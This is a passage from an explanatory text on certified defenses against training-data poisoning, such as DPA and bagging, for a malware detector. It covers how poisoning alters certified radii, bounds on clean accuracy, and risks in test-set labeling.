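Published curves are usually calculated from clean training data, but a company that trains on a public malware feed may have only the poisoned version. A certificate calculated on that version still shows what prediction clean data would have produced, provided the attacker made no more changes than the certified radius allows.

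The certificate has to cover the changes that would turn the poisoned data back into clean data. If outsiders can only insert files, those changes are deletions. The company therefore needs a deletion certificate for poisoning that has already happened and an insertion certificate for files that may arrive later. As shown earlier, the two radii can differ greatly for bagging but are the same for DPA.

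The company also cannot measure clean accuracy directly, but certificates can put limits on it. For the toy detector described earlier, they put accuracy after an attack with four changes between 40% and 90%. If the detector's training data is already suspect, the 80% that the company measures is accuracy after any attack that has taken place. Clean accuracy then lies between 40% and 90%, provided the attacker made at most four changes.

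Poisoning can also change the certified radii. In the DPA example with 50 models, 30 voted for the correct digit, 7, and 12 for 1, which gave a radius of 8. Suppose an attacker changes five models' votes from 7 to 1. The ensemble still answers 7, by 25 votes to 17, but the radius falls to 3. The answer is the same as with clean data, but the new certificate can't guarantee this because it covers only three changes and the attacker made five.

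If the attacker has changed 20 votes instead, 1 wins by 32 to 10 with a radius of 11. The certificate is valid, because it guarantees only that clean data would also give 1 if the attacker made at most 11 changes. But the attacker made 20, and the company has a wrong answer with a larger radius than the right answer had before the attack. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the data is clean.

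With DPA, each inserted or deleted example can change the radius of an unchanged prediction by at most one. If the attacker has already made t such changes, the clean and poisoned curves therefore satisfy

clean CA_(r+t) ≤ poisoned CA_r ≤ clean CA_(r−t),

where the upper limit applies for r ≥ t. The company can use this to estimate the clean curve only if it has a limit on t from some other source, such as records of who submitted each file.

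Measuring certified accuracy also requires correct labels for the test set. If the company takes its test files from the same feed, an attacker may influence which files end up in the test set, or even how they are labeled. The certificates for individual predictions would remain valid, but the certified accuracy could be misleading.

Bounds from attacks can help with suspect data because they identify specific training examples. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who disagrees with a model's decision could look for a small set of training labels that may have determined it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, could ask the lender to check those labels and contest the decision if any were wrong. Even if those labels were all correct, others could still be wrong, since different sets of flips can lead to the same decision.
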